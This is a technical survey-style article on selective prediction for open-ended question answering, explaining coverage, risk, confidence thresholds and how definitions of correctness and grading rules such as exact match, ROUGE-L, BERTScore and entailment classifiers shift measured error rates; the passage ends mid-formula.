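# Selective Prediction for Open-Ended Question Answering When Correctness Is Hard to Grade

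## Answering only when confident, with multiple-choice and free-text questions

Selective prediction makes a question-answering system more reliable by letting it decline some questions. The system gives each answer a score. If the score is high enough, the user sees the answer; otherwise the system replies that it does not know or passes the question to a person. The system answers fewer questions, but a smaller share of its answers are wrong. The operator usually wants to keep that share below a limit chosen in advance, such as 5%. *Adaptation with Self-Evaluation to Improve Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a trivia question, "Which vitamin helps regulate blood clotting?" OPT-2.7B, a small language model from Meta, answered vitamin C. The right answer is vitamin K, and a user who trusted the model could have taken the wrong medicine. A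 selective system withholds such an answer if its score is too low.

The idea of answering only when confident is much older than language models. C. K. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, showed that a pattern-recognition machine should refuse to classify an input when the probability of the most likely class falls below a threshold. Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-Free Selective Classification*, studied how far a classifier can reduce its errors by rejecting inputs. Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, took trained image classifiers and chose a threshold that keeps the error rate under a set limit with high probability. All of this work concerned classification, where the possible outputs are listed beforehand. Open-ended questions to a language model have no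 such list, which makes it much harder to tell when an answer is wrong.

### The parts of the system

A language model answers the question, and a separate calculation produces a confidence score, which is meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be correct. For a multiple-choice question, the simplest score is the probability that the model assigns to the option it picks. Some researchers instead compute an uncertainty score, which is meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. Lin and Dong (2026) point out in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* that changing the sign of an uncertainty score turns it into a confidence score without changing any decision to answer or abstain. The system accepts an answer if its confidence score reaches a fixed threshold and abstains otherwise.

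The system's builder also needs a grader, which gives each answer a correctness label of correct or wrong. The grader may be a matching rule, a person, or a judge model, which is a language model prompted to decide whether an answer is correct. Before the system is deployed, the grader normally checks the system's answers against a dataset that stores a reference answer with each question. Real users' questions come without reference answers, so the system must decide whether to answer using only its confidence score.

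Two quantities describe the result. Coverage is the share of all questions whose answers the system accepts. True risk is the share of accepted answers that are wrong under a stated definition of correctness. With s for the confidence score and τ for the threshold:

coverage(τ) = P(s ≥ τ)

true risk(τ) = P(wrong | s ≥ τ) = P(wrong and s ≥ τ) / P(s ≥ τ)

Lin and Dong call this ratio the "selection-conditioned error rate", while Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023) call it the "false discovery rate" in *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models*. "Selective risk" is also common. Because the ratio excludes abstentions, a system that answers one easy question in a thousand can have a true risk of zero, so a risk figure means little without the coverage.

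### Ten questions with options

Suppose that a model answers ten multiple-choice questions with four options each. The example is fictitious, and the table sorts the answers by confidence.

| | Question | Right option | Model's option | Confidence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra | Canberra | 0.99 | correct |
| 2 | Who wrote *Frankenstein*? | Mary Shelley | Mary Shelley | 0.97 | correct |
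| 3 | In what year did the Berlin Wall fall? | 1989 | 1989 | 0.94 | correct |
| 4 | Which vitamin helps regulate blood clotting? | Vitamin K | Vitamin C | 0.90 | wrong |
| 5 | How high is Mount Everest, in metres? | 8,849 | 8,849 | 0.86 | correct |
| 6 | Which of these countries borders Switzerland? | Austria | Austria | 0.79 | correct |
| 7 | Who discovered oxygen? | Joseph Priestley | Joseph Priestley | 0.71 | correct |
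| 8 | What is the longest river in Asia? | Yangtze | Mekong | 0.62 | wrong |
| 9 | Which gas makes up most of Titan's atmosphere? | Nitrogen | Nitrogen | 0.48 | correct |
| 10 | In what year did the Thirty Years' War end? | 1648 | 1618 | 0.35 | wrong |

At a threshold of 0.92, the system accepts three answers, all correct, so the risk on these questions is 0% at 30% coverage. At 0.70, it accepts seven answers, one of them wrong, so the risk is 1/7, or about 14%, at 70% coverage. At 0.30, it accepts all ten answers and the risk is 30%. An operator who can tolerate a 15% risk would choose 0.70. An operator who wants a risk of at most 5% would need 0.92, which rejects four correct answers along with the three wrong ones.

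Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve. Here the risk starts at zero, rises to 25% when the vitamin answer is included at 40% coverage, falls to 14% at 70%, and then rises unevenly to 30%. (Chen and colleagues plot accuracy instead of risk, which turns the curve upside down.) A good confidence score ranks wrong answers low, which keeps the curve close to zero for as long as possible. A score unrelated to correctness would give a curve that stays around 30%. The bump at 40% appears because the vitamin answer is wrong but scores higher than four of the correct ones, so no threshold can remove it without removing them too. A stricter threshold therefore does not always lower the risk, since dropping correct answers while keeping this one raises it.

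Ten questions are too few to guarantee a low risk. A system with a true risk of 20% gets three answers in a row right about half the time, so three correct answers out of three at 0.92 are weak evidence that the risk is low. Procedures for setting a threshold therefore use a calibration set, a larger collection of graded questions and answers held out from training. They aim to keep the true risk at or below a target risk α, except with a small failure probability δ that the calibration set was unrepresentative.

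### The same questions without options

The labels in the table required no judgment, because a program can compare the letter the model chose with the letter in the key. Testers grade this way in practice. For example, Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares language models, lists two multiple-choice tests in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, and for both it uses a text pattern to extract the chosen letter from the reply.

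The same questions can also be asked without answer options. If we assume for simplicity that the confidence scores don't change and the threshold is 0.70, the system again accepts the first seven answers. "Canberra" is still correct as the capital of Australia, and "vitamin C" is still wrong, but the other five answers are harder to grade.

The model answers the *Frankenstein* question with "Percy Shelley's second wife", a paraphrase that identifies the right person without naming her. Its Berlin Wall answer, "10 November 1989", gives the wrong day, since the crossings opened on the 9th, but the question asked only for the year, which is right. Its Everest answer, "about 8,850 metres", is a metre off but good enough for most purposes. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) gives a stricter case, a question that asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place.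 The reference answer is 24.8, and "25" counts as partially correct while "28.0" counts as incorrect. A grader with only two labels would have to mark "25" either correct or incorrect.

The question about Switzerland has to be reworded for the free-text version because "which of these" needs a list of options. "Name a country that borders Switzerland" has five right answers, but the dataset stores only one. The model writes "Liechtenstein". When asked who discovered oxygen, it writes "Carl Wilhelm Scheele", who isolated the gas before Priestley but published later. The multiple-choice version avoided the dispute over who deserves credit because Scheele was not among the options.

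The measured risk for the seven accepted answers depends on how they are graded. A rule that requires the exact words of the reference answer passes only "Canberra", giving a risk of 6/7, or 86%. A knowledgeable but strict person, who allows paraphrases and alternative answers, rejects three, including the false date and the rounded height, for a risk of 43%. A lenient person rejects only the vitamin C answer, for a risk of 14%. The answers, threshold and coverage are the same in each case, but only the lenient person's grading meets a 15% risk target.

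Lee and colleagues call the gap between true correctness and what such a rule records "metric misalignment". They attribute it to both exact matching and a common measure of word overlap, since neither allows for several valid answers to one question. Exact matching is too strict, and in their experiments a selection rule learned from its labels became so conservative that it was useless. An overly strict grader reduces coverage, but an overly lenient one is worse because the system then gives users more wrong answers than the operator believes.

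The author of a multiple-choice question marks one option right and the other three wrong before any model sees it, so a program can detect errors. The author may have marked the wrong option or written a question with two defensible ones, but the marking does not depend on how a model words its reply. With free text, as Chen and colleagues note, the set of possible answers is infinite, so no author can mark them all in advance. A person or program has to judge whether each new answer agrees with the reference answer closely enough for the purpose. That judgement can be mistaken, and two careful people can disagree about it.

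Measured risk is the share of accepted answers that the grader marks wrong. On multiple-choice questions with a correct answer key, it equals true risk on any given set of answers. On free-text questions, it can be higher or lower than true risk, and the procedure that sets the threshold cannot detect the difference because the grader's labels are its only evidence about correctness. A guarantee computed from those labels therefore applies to measured risk and may not hold for true risk.

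Lin and Dong tested language models of seven and eight billion parameters on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, and on CoQA, a set of conversational questions with free-text answers. With a target risk of 15%, the average error rate among accepted answers was 13.8% on MedMCQA, at 58.7% coverage, and 14.3% on CoQA, at 46.2% coverage. These rates measure different things, since the MedMCQA rate counts wrong options and the CoQA rate counts answers that failed whatever criterion of matching words or matching meaning was used to judge correctness. The CoQA rate doesn't show how well that criterion agrees with a careful reader. Lin and Dong sensibly require the correctness rule to be fixed before calibration and left unchanged afterwards. Otherwise, an operator in the ten-question example could reduce the measured risk from 86% to 14% by changing graders, without improving any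 answers.

### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience tests how well a model decides when to abstain without an outside score or threshold. Jackson and colleagues built the benchmark for the firm Artificial Analysis, using difficult factual questions with short, exact answers in fields such as law, health and software engineering. They instruct the model to answer only if it is confident and tell it that abstaining is better than a wrong answer. The current version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions. A judge model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

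From these counts the firm computes what it calls the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

By this measure, some of the strongest models guess often. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 17 November, gives 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. The lowest rates on the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* are 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. So an instruction to abstain when unsure works well on some models, but others still guess on more than half of the questions they fail to get right. Those models leave many wrong answers for an outside confidence score and threshold to catch.

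The 59% is the share of incorrect answers among the questions Astra failed to answer correctly, not among all its answers. It gave a partial answer or none to the other 41% of those questions. True risk divides the incorrect answers by all answers given, and the two rates can differ widely. On the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has the highest accuracy, 79% of all questions, and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, so about 12% of its replies were incorrect. Its hallucination rate is therefore roughly 57% of the 21% of questions it did not get right, while its error rate among the answers it gave is 12% or 13%.

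A model can also have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. A model that abstained on every question would score 0%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 8%. The net score has a milder form of the same weakness. Abstaining on every question earns a net score of zero, which Jackson and colleagues calculated would have ranked fourth among 36 models in their first round of tests.

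The risk estimate of 12% or 13% for Fable 5.2 counts partially correct answers as acceptable. Of its replies, 79% were correct, 12% were incorrect, and about 9% were partial answers or abstentions. If all of that 9% were abstentions, the risk is 13% regardless of how partial answers are graded. If all of it were partial answers, and answers such as "25" for "24.8" count as errors, the risk is 21%.

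## Deciding what counts as a correct answer

The operator has to decide whether "25" counts as correct when the reference answer is 24.8. A grader can't settle this, because it depends on what the operator means by "correct". The operator must also decide how to treat added details, missing details, ambiguous questions and refusals. These choices each change the true risk as well as the measured risk, so the operator should write them down before grading starts.

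### True, or supported by the reference

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and replies "Paris, on the Seine", while the reference answer is "Paris". The added detail is true but is not in the reference. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two definitions that lead to different grades for this reply. Under reference faithfulness, an answer is at fault if it makes any claim that the reference does not support. Under factual correctness, it is at fault only if it contradicts the reference or makes a specific claim that is false.

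In symbols, a is the answer, R is the set of reference answers, and claims(a) is the set of separate claims in the answer. R ⊨ c means that the reference gives enough evidence for claim c, and R ⊨ ¬c means that it contradicts c. A value of 1 marks a fault, which Valjakka and colleagues call a hallucination:

y_faith(a, R) = 1 if some c in claims(a) has R ⊭ c, and 0 otherwise

y_fact(a, R) = 1 if some c in claims(a) has R ⊨ ¬c, or is verifiable and false, and 0 otherwise

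"Verifiable" here means specific enough to check, such as a name, date, number or place. The definitions differ because a reference can fail to support a claim without contradicting it. Four kinds of answer show where that matters:

| Answer | Kind | y_faith | y_fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | correct, nothing added | 0 | 0 |
| "Paris, founded in 1887" | correct, with a false detail | 1 | 1 |
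| "Lyon" | contradicts the reference | 1 | 1 |
| "Paris, on the Seine" | correct, with a true detail | 1 | 0 |

Faithfulness and factual correctness differ only in the last row, but that case is common because language models often add true details. Faithfulness is a sensible test when the system must answer from a given document, as in summarising a report, because a true statement from elsewhere still departs from the source. But it penalises informative answers when the references are one-word answers to questions about the world. Valjakka and colleagues found that most judge models agreed better with people when instructed to apply factual correctness instead of faithfulness.

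Factual correctness needs two additions to serve as a correctness label for selective prediction. First, the formula counts any contradiction of the reference as a fault, even if the reference is wrong, so the operator has to check the references separately. Second, an answer can be free of faults without answering the question. "A large city in Europe" contains no falsehood, and "I am not sure" makes no claim about France. Valjakka and colleagues give the second reply a 0, and they tell judge models that vague answers are incorrect but not hallucinated. The definition of a correct answer must therefore also require the information the question asked for.

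### A false detail beside a correct answer

The answer "Paris, founded in 1887" names the right city but gives a false date. Valjakka and colleagues mark the whole answer as a fault because they hold that a correct core does not make up for a false specific detail elsewhere. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) take nearly the opposite view in *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions. They instruct the judge model to consider only the direct answer and ignore the rest of the reply unless it contradicts the reference answer. The Paris answer would pass despite its false date, but "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" fails as a list of Barack Obama's children because the reference has only two names.

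The definition of a correct answer can change scores substantially. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) scored eight language models on questions about current facts, first on the answer alone and then on both the answer and the time reference in the model's explanation. On questions drawn from Wikipedia, the second score was 21.7% lower on average, because some replies with correct answers failed the check on the time reference.

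The stricter rule also makes risk depend on how much a model writes. If each added detail has an independent 5% chance of being false, adding four details causes about 19% of otherwise correct answers to be marked wrong. The rule is reasonable if the user sees the full reply and may act on any part of it. If the system shows only the extracted short answer, the operator can ignore the other details because they cannot mislead anyone.

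### Which way the implication runs

Lee and colleagues rewrite the reference answer as a full sentence and count the model's answer as correct if it entails that sentence, meaning that the sentence must be true if the answer is. A correct answer must therefore contain at least as much information as the reference.

One of their questions asks when the film about Benjamin Button came out, and the reference is 25 December 2008. The answer "It came out on 25 December 2008 and starred Brad Pitt" entails the reference, so it counts as correct. "It came out in 2008" counts as wrong because it doesn't entail the reference, since the film could have opened in March. Both labels would flip if the reference had to entail the answer instead, because the reference entails that the film came out in 2008 but not that Brad Pitt starred in it.

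Requiring the reference to entail the answer is the same as requiring reference faithfulness, because the reference must support everything in the answer. This test passes answers that say too little. Lee and colleagues instead require the answer to entail the reference, which allows extra claims, even false ones. For example, "It came out on 25 December 2008 and starred Tom Hanks" passes because it entails the right date. Requiring entailment in both directions would allow only paraphrases of the reference. For questions about the world, it is better to require that the answer entail what the question asks for and contain no false specific claim.

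Lee and colleagues do not apply their own definition strictly. Their table of examples marks "released in 2008" as correct against the reference with the full date, although the answer also gets the film's title wrong. That label fits the reverse direction, or a looser rule that forbids only contradictions. Their method for automatically labeling further answers also uses a looser standard, because its score is one minus the estimated probability of a contradiction. Most people would probably accept "2008" as well, because someone who asks when a film came out often wants only the year.

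The question is therefore a better guide than the reference to how much an answer must contain. Haas and colleagues give the example of a question about the episode of *Grey's Anatomy* in which two characters legally marry. The reference is "Season 7, Episode 20: White Wedding", but they instruct graders to accept either the number or the title, though neither alone entails the full reference. For numerical answers, the original SimpleQA instructions required a match to the last significant figure, but Haas and colleagues wrote an acceptable range into each reference. Counts up to 50 must usually be exact, while medium-sized quantities get a margin of about 1% and very large ones about 5%. The reply "8,333" to a question about the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 changed from incorrect to correct because it falls within the range around the reference, 8,282. On the same 1,073 questions, these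 ranges raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4.

### Questions with several answers, and wrong references

A question can have more than one right answer because it is ambiguous or because several answers are right under the same interpretation. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) calls a question ambiguous if its valid answers conflict under any single interpretation. "Capital of Georgia" is ambiguous because Tbilisi is right for the country and Atlanta for the US state. "Name a country that borders Switzerland" is not ambiguous, since Austria and Liechtenstein are both right under the same interpretation. For a question like this, the operator only needs a complete list of answers, or a grader who knows that the stored answer is an example.

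For an ambiguous question, the operator has to decide whether to accept an answer to any valid reading. *FinInteract* (2026) tested three models on 200 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions with several stored answers. The models gave a valid answer to a reading other than the intended one 55–66% of the time. Those answers count as correct only if any reading is accepted. Accepting any reading avoids penalizing a model for information missing from the question, but the resulting risk figure then leaves out users who asked about the country of Georgia and got the capital of the US state. A stricter definition could require the reply to state its interpretation.

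Even AmbigQA's lists of answers are unreliable. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) reports that some entries omit readings, some contain factual errors, and some questions have only one answer unless reworded. It builds a set of 100 questions from entries checked and repaired by hand. One is whether a red bell pepper is a fruit or a vegetable, and the answer differs between botany and cooking.

Ordinary benchmarks have the same problem on a smaller scale. *A²Search* (2025) collected answers from five models and used a program to check whether the evidence supported any answer other than the stored one. It found valid alternatives for 7.0% of questions in TriviaQA, 12.7% in Natural Questions (Google searches), and 19.7% in MuSiQue (questions that require several steps). These estimates are rough because the program can misjudge evidence and the models may not have produced every valid alternative.

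References also go out of date. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) cite a 2023 dataset that still lists China, not India, as the world's most populous country. They picked out questions whose answers can change and searched the web for the answers as of July 2025. The stored answer didn't match the search result for 37% of these questions in TriviaQA and 24% in Natural Questions. Such questions are rare in both datasets, so outdated references make up only about 0.8% of TriviaQA and 2.5% of Natural Questions. Both figures may be too high, since people who checked 105 of the search results found about a tenth of them inaccurate.

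Haas and colleagues' audit of SimpleQA found more faults. Of the 1,218 questions left after removing duplicates and balancing the topics, they dropped 101 because the question was clearly ambiguous or the sources pointed to different answers, and another 44 because the sources disagreed about a number by more than 5%. Together, that is 12% of the questions. The share in SimpleQA as a whole is probably lower, because the earlier steps favoured questions that three leading models had all answered "incorrectly", and a question with a bad reference is likely to be among them. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of the expert-level test Humanity's Last Exam, cites an analysis by the research organisation FutureHouse, which estimated that about 30% of the original test's chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong.

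Bad references are especially common for answers that a grader marks wrong. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) reports a hand check of 100 TriviaQA questions that found three wrong references and five incomplete ones. All three wrong references came from a group of 25 questions where the model's answers had been marked wrong, and none came from the matching group of 25 where they had been marked correct. The sample is tiny, but the pattern is expected, because a grader with a wrong reference rejects any answer that doesn't repeat the reference's mistake, including the right answer. If a system makes few errors, a few bad references can account for much of its measured risk.

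Deleting the faulty questions is the simplest remedy, and correcting a wrong or outdated reference takes little more than a search. But users will keep asking ambiguous questions, and if those are deleted from the calibration set, it provides no evidence about how the system handles them at the chosen threshold.

### "I don't know", partial answers and unanswerable questions

A system can accept a reply in which the model declines to answer. Haas and colleagues give such replies a third label, "not attempted". Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, got 19.2% of their 1,000 questions right and 16.3% wrong, and did not attempt the other 64.5%. If a threshold let every reply through, the risk would be 16% with the non-answers counted as correct, 81% with them counted as wrong, and 46% with them excluded as abstentions. The third treatment is best for selective prediction because the user has received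 no answer, so the reply belongs with the system's other abstentions. Coverage then falls from 100% to 35.5%.

Hedged and partial replies need their own rules. Under Haas and colleagues' instructions, a reply that expresses doubt but settles on one answer is graded on that answer. A reply that lists several possibilities without choosing counts as not attempted, so listing guesses earns no credit. When a question asks for the names of both of Obama's children, "Malia" alone is incorrect, but naming Malia and admitting uncertainty about the other counts as not attempted.

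Some questions can't be answered correctly, because nobody knows the answer or because the question rests on a false assumption. The operator could label every specific answer to them as wrong, which keeps two labels for attempted answers. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, argues for three labels: correct, wrong although the question was answerable, and unanswerable. He separates the last two because ordinary confidence scores detect wrong answers to answerable questions much better than they detect unanswerable questions. Wagner tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on SelfAware, a dataset of answerable and unanswerable questions. A classifier trained on the models' confidence in their answers ranked an answerable question above an unanswerable one only 54–67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier trained on the models' internal activations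 did so 97–99% of the time.

Wagner therefore sets two thresholds, one on confidence and one on answerability, and the system answers only if both scores are high enough. The system may answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and may give at most 50% of the answers that would be wrong on answerable ones. The allowed probability of exceeding either limit is 10%. With Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the two-threshold rule met both limits and gave 75% of the model's correct answers. A single confidence threshold had to be so strict that it gave only 31%. A third rule, which merged the two signals into one score, reached 81%, but it does not show whether a question was rejected because it seemed unanswerable or because the answer seemed likely to be wrong.

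The test set had only 16 correct answers, so these percentages represent 12, 5 and 13 answers. The advantage was also not general, since the two-threshold rule met both limits on only two of the five models. The near-perfect detection of unanswerable questions is due in large part to the dataset, because a classifier given only the words of the question, with no information from the model, scored 87%. On CREPE, a set of real Reddit questions, some of which rest on false assumptions, the classifier trained on internal activations fell to 69–73%, which was still better than confidence at 50–58%.

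Wagner's limits also apply to the share of each kind of bad answer that gets through, whereas true risk is the share of bad answers among those accepted, so a system can meet the limits and still have a high true risk. Llama-3.1-8B answered 42% of the answerable questions correctly. Given 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions, it would therefore get 63 of the answerable ones right and 87 wrong. A system that accepted 75% of the correct answers and as many bad answers as the limits allow would accept about 47 correct answers, 44 wrong ones and 22 answers to unanswerable questions, for a true risk of 58%. In the sample that Wagner used to check the limits, far fewer bad answers got through, and at those rates the true risk would be roughly 23%. An operator who also wants a guarantee on true risk has to set a separate limit on it.

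The definition must also cover replies that dispute the question. If any objection to a premise counts as correct, a model can score well by objecting to every question. When Wagner told Llama-3.1-8B to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of the questions that had one, but also 57% of those that did not. An objection should count as correct only if the premise is false and the correction is right. The label "unanswerable" can also be wrong. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) examined 100 questions that its detector had apparently misclassified, and attributed 26 of them to errors in the dataset's annotations.

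### A specification for one question

"When did the movie Benjamin Button come out?" is ambiguous as it stands, because the film opened in the United States on 25 December 2008 and in Britain on 6 February 2009. An operator could reword it as "When did *The Curious Case of Benjamin Button* open in US cinemas?" and keep 25 December 2008 as the reference. The remaining choices could go as follows under a strict definition, which allows only paraphrases of the reference, and a factual one:

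| Choice | Strict definition | Factual definition |
|---|---|---|
| Precision required | full date | year |
| True detail not in the reference | makes the answer wrong | allowed |
| False detail | makes the answer wrong | makes the answer wrong |
| Reply that settles on no answer | abstention | abstention |

Five possible replies then get these labels:

| Reply | Strict label | Factual label |
|---|---|---|
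| "Christmas Day 2008" | correct | correct |
| "25 December 2008, directed by David Fincher" | wrong | correct |
| "25 December 2008, directed by Steven Spielberg" | wrong | wrong |
| "2008" | wrong | correct |
| "Late 2008 or early 2009, I'm not sure" | abstention | abstention |

If all five replies pass the confidence threshold, four count as accepted answers because the last is an abstention. The true risk is 75% under the strict definition and 25% under the factual one. Requiring the full date would raise the factual risk to 50%, and ignoring side details while still accepting the year would lower it to zero.

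## Grading by string matching, word overlap and entailment

Once the operator has defined a correct answer, a grader has to apply the definition to thousands of replies. The graders that need the least computation use fixed rules to compare each answer with its reference answer. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers from 2020 to March 2026 on uncertainty in generated text. Nineteen used word overlap, 14 used exact or fuzzy matching, 11 used similarity of meaning and 26 used a judge model; some used several. Of the 61 papers with an automated grader, only 14 checked it against human judgments.

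### Exact match, token F1 and ROUGE-L

Exact match marks an answer correct if it is identical to any of the stored references after both texts are normalised. The standard normalisation, as Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, converts text to lower case and deletes punctuation and articles. This occasionally causes errors. For example, if the reference is "Vitamin A", normalisation deletes the "A" as an article, so the answer "vitamin" is marked correct.

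Suppose the question is who played Draco Malfoy in the Harry Potter films, and the reference is "Tom Felton". The answer "tom felton." passes, but "Tom Felton played Draco Malfoy in all eight films, from 2001 to 2011" fails because it contains other words, even though it is also right.

Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words (tokens):

precision = shared words / words in the answer

recall = shared words / words in the reference

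F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The long answer has 13 words and shares two with the reference. Its precision is 2/13, its recall is 2/2, and its F1 is 4/15, or 0.27. The operator needs a cut-off to turn F1 into a label, and this correct answer is a false fail at a cut-off of either 0.3 or 0.5.

ROUGE-L uses the same formulas but replaces the number of shared words with the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Here that series is "tom felton", so ROUGE-L is also 0.27.

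A false pass is easy to produce when the reference is a full sentence. Let the reference be "Tom Felton played Draco Malfoy in all eight films" and the answer "Rupert Grint played Draco Malfoy in all eight films". Seven of the nine words match, in the same order, so precision, recall, F1 and ROUGE-L are all 7/9, or 0.78. The answer names the wrong actor and passes at any usual cut-off. The last row of the table shows a case where word order matters, from a question about the 1998 World Cup final:

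| Reference | Answer | Exact match | Token F1 | ROUGE-L | Right label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Felton | Tom Felton played Draco Malfoy in all eight films, from 2001 to 2011 | fail | 0.27 | 0.27 | correct |
| Tom Felton played Draco Malfoy in all eight films | Rupert Grint played Draco Malfoy in all eight films | fail | 0.78 | 0.78 | wrong |
| France beat Brazil | Brazil beat France | fail | 1.00 | 0.33 | wrong |

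Because exact match fails almost every full sentence, many testers use containment, which passes an answer if the reference answer appears anywhere in it. Aji and Cohn (2025) used it for open questions in *LORAXBENCH*, a test of 20 Indonesian languages, though they note that it may be too strict. Containment passes the long Tom Felton answer, but it also passes "Rupert Grint, not Tom Felton" and a reply that lists every actor in the cast.

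### Embedding similarity and entailment

Word overlap gives no credit for synonyms. To allow for them, a neural network can turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The grading rule computes the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, u·v / (|u||v|), and passes the answer if the cosine exceeds a cut-off. BERTScore, a related measure, gives each word its own embedding, pairs it with the most similar word in the other text, and combines the similarities into precision, recall and F1.

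These measures work badly when a wrong answer is closely related to the right one. *PEDANTS* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) found that BERTScore and a similar trained matcher often gave high scores to pairs such as "king" and "queen" or "left" and "right". Wrong answers to factual questions are often closely related to the right ones, because a model that doesn't know which king is correct usually names another king.

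An entailment classifier is, in principle, better suited to the task. Given two texts, it predicts whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. *SAFER* (2025), a method for limiting the risk of language models' answers, uses a classifier built on the language model DeBERTa-large as one of its graders. This grader counts an answer as correct only if the classifier predicts that the answer and the reference entail each other. "Rupert Grint played Draco Malfoy" should fail, despite the shared words, because it does not entail that Tom Felton did.

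A two-way entailment test accepts only paraphrases of the reference, so an operator who wants to accept answers with true added details should test only whether the answer entails the reference. A bare name such as "Tom Felton" makes no claim, so a program should first combine it with the question to form a sentence. The entailment label is still a classifier's prediction, and it can be wrong on texts unlike the classifier's training data.

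### Two human studies from 2023

In 2023, two groups measured how much grading by matching rules differs from human judgement. The models they studied are now obsolete, but the rules have not changed.

Kamalloo and colleagues collected answers from 12 systems to 301 questions from Natural Questions. Two of the researchers labelled each answer without seeing the reference, using a search engine when needed, and a third person settled disagreements. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, got 12.6% of the questions right by exact match and 71.4% by human judgement when given only the question. Exact match therefore rejected at least 82% of its correct answers. EMDR², a retrieval system with the best exact-match score, rose much less, from 53.2% to 73.1%. InstructGPT scored higher than EMDR² by human judgement, at 75.8%, when it was first shown 64 sample questions and answers.

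The group then sorted the 493 answers that people accepted and exact match rejected. Half meant the same as the reference but used different words, as with "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" and "B. R. Ambedkar". Another 21% answered questions with several valid answers, and 15% were more or less specific than the reference, such as "1960" for "July 4, 1960". Ambiguous questions and wrong references accounted for 14%. Better matching can handle many differences in wording, but it cannot add valid answers that are missing from the references.

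Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, built EVOUNA, a larger collection of human-labelled answers from five systems to 3,020 questions from Natural Questions and 1,938 from TriviaQA. One system, DPR+FiD, finds relevant passages and writes a short answer from them. On Natural Questions it scored 59.2% by exact match and 68.9% by human judgement. The other four were language models that wrote much longer answers, so Wang and colleagues graded them by containment. GPT-4 scored 61.8% by containment and 78.8% by human judgement.

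Kamalloo and colleagues judged whether an answer was true, while Wang and colleagues judged it against the reference, even when the reference was factually wrong. Wang and colleagues' human labels therefore do not show errors caused by bad references.

Wang and colleagues also report how often each rule was wrong in each direction, pooled over the five systems on Natural Questions. Converted to the rates used here, with every answer accepted, their figures are:

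| Rule | False pass rate | False fail rate | Measured risk | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match or containment | 4% | 20% | 41% | 28% |
| BERTScore, cut-off 0.5 | 52% | 20% | 28% | 28% |

Matching rarely passes a wrong answer, but it fails a fifth of the correct ones, so it overstates the risk. BERTScore passes more than half of the wrong answers, yet its estimate of the overall risk is almost exactly right because it fails about as many correct answers as it passes wrong ones. These errors would not cancel in a set with a different share of wrong answers, such as the answers that a confidence threshold lets through. BERTScore may pass so many wrong answers partly because Wang and colleagues attached the question to both the answer and the reference before comparing them, so even a wrong answer shares many words with the reference.

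### Why one cut-off does not suit all answers

Papers on confidence scores use quite different cut-offs for grading answers, often taken from earlier papers. *SAFER* and *Semantic Density* (2024) count an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L exceeds 0.3, while *HIDE and Seek* (2025) requires 0.5. For embedding similarity, *HIDE and Seek* requires 0.9, while Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) require 0.7 in *COIN*, a method for selective prediction with a risk guarantee. *Word-Sequence Entropy* (2024) counts an answer as correct if either measure exceeds 0.5. The 0.9 and 0.7 cut-offs are not directly comparable because *HIDE and Seek* and *COIN* compute similarity with different neural networks.

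The choice of ROUGE-L cut-off changes the measured risk. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) graded the same answers to CoQA, a set of conversational questions, at two cut-offs. Accuracy was 82.4% at 0.3 and 76.6% at 0.5, so the measured risk with no abstentions was 17.6% or 23.4%. An operator with a target risk of 20% would accept every answer at 0.3 but have to reject some at 0.5.

No cut-off is right for every question, because the score depends heavily on length. If an answer of n words contains the whole of an r-word reference, then

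F1 = 2r / (n + r)

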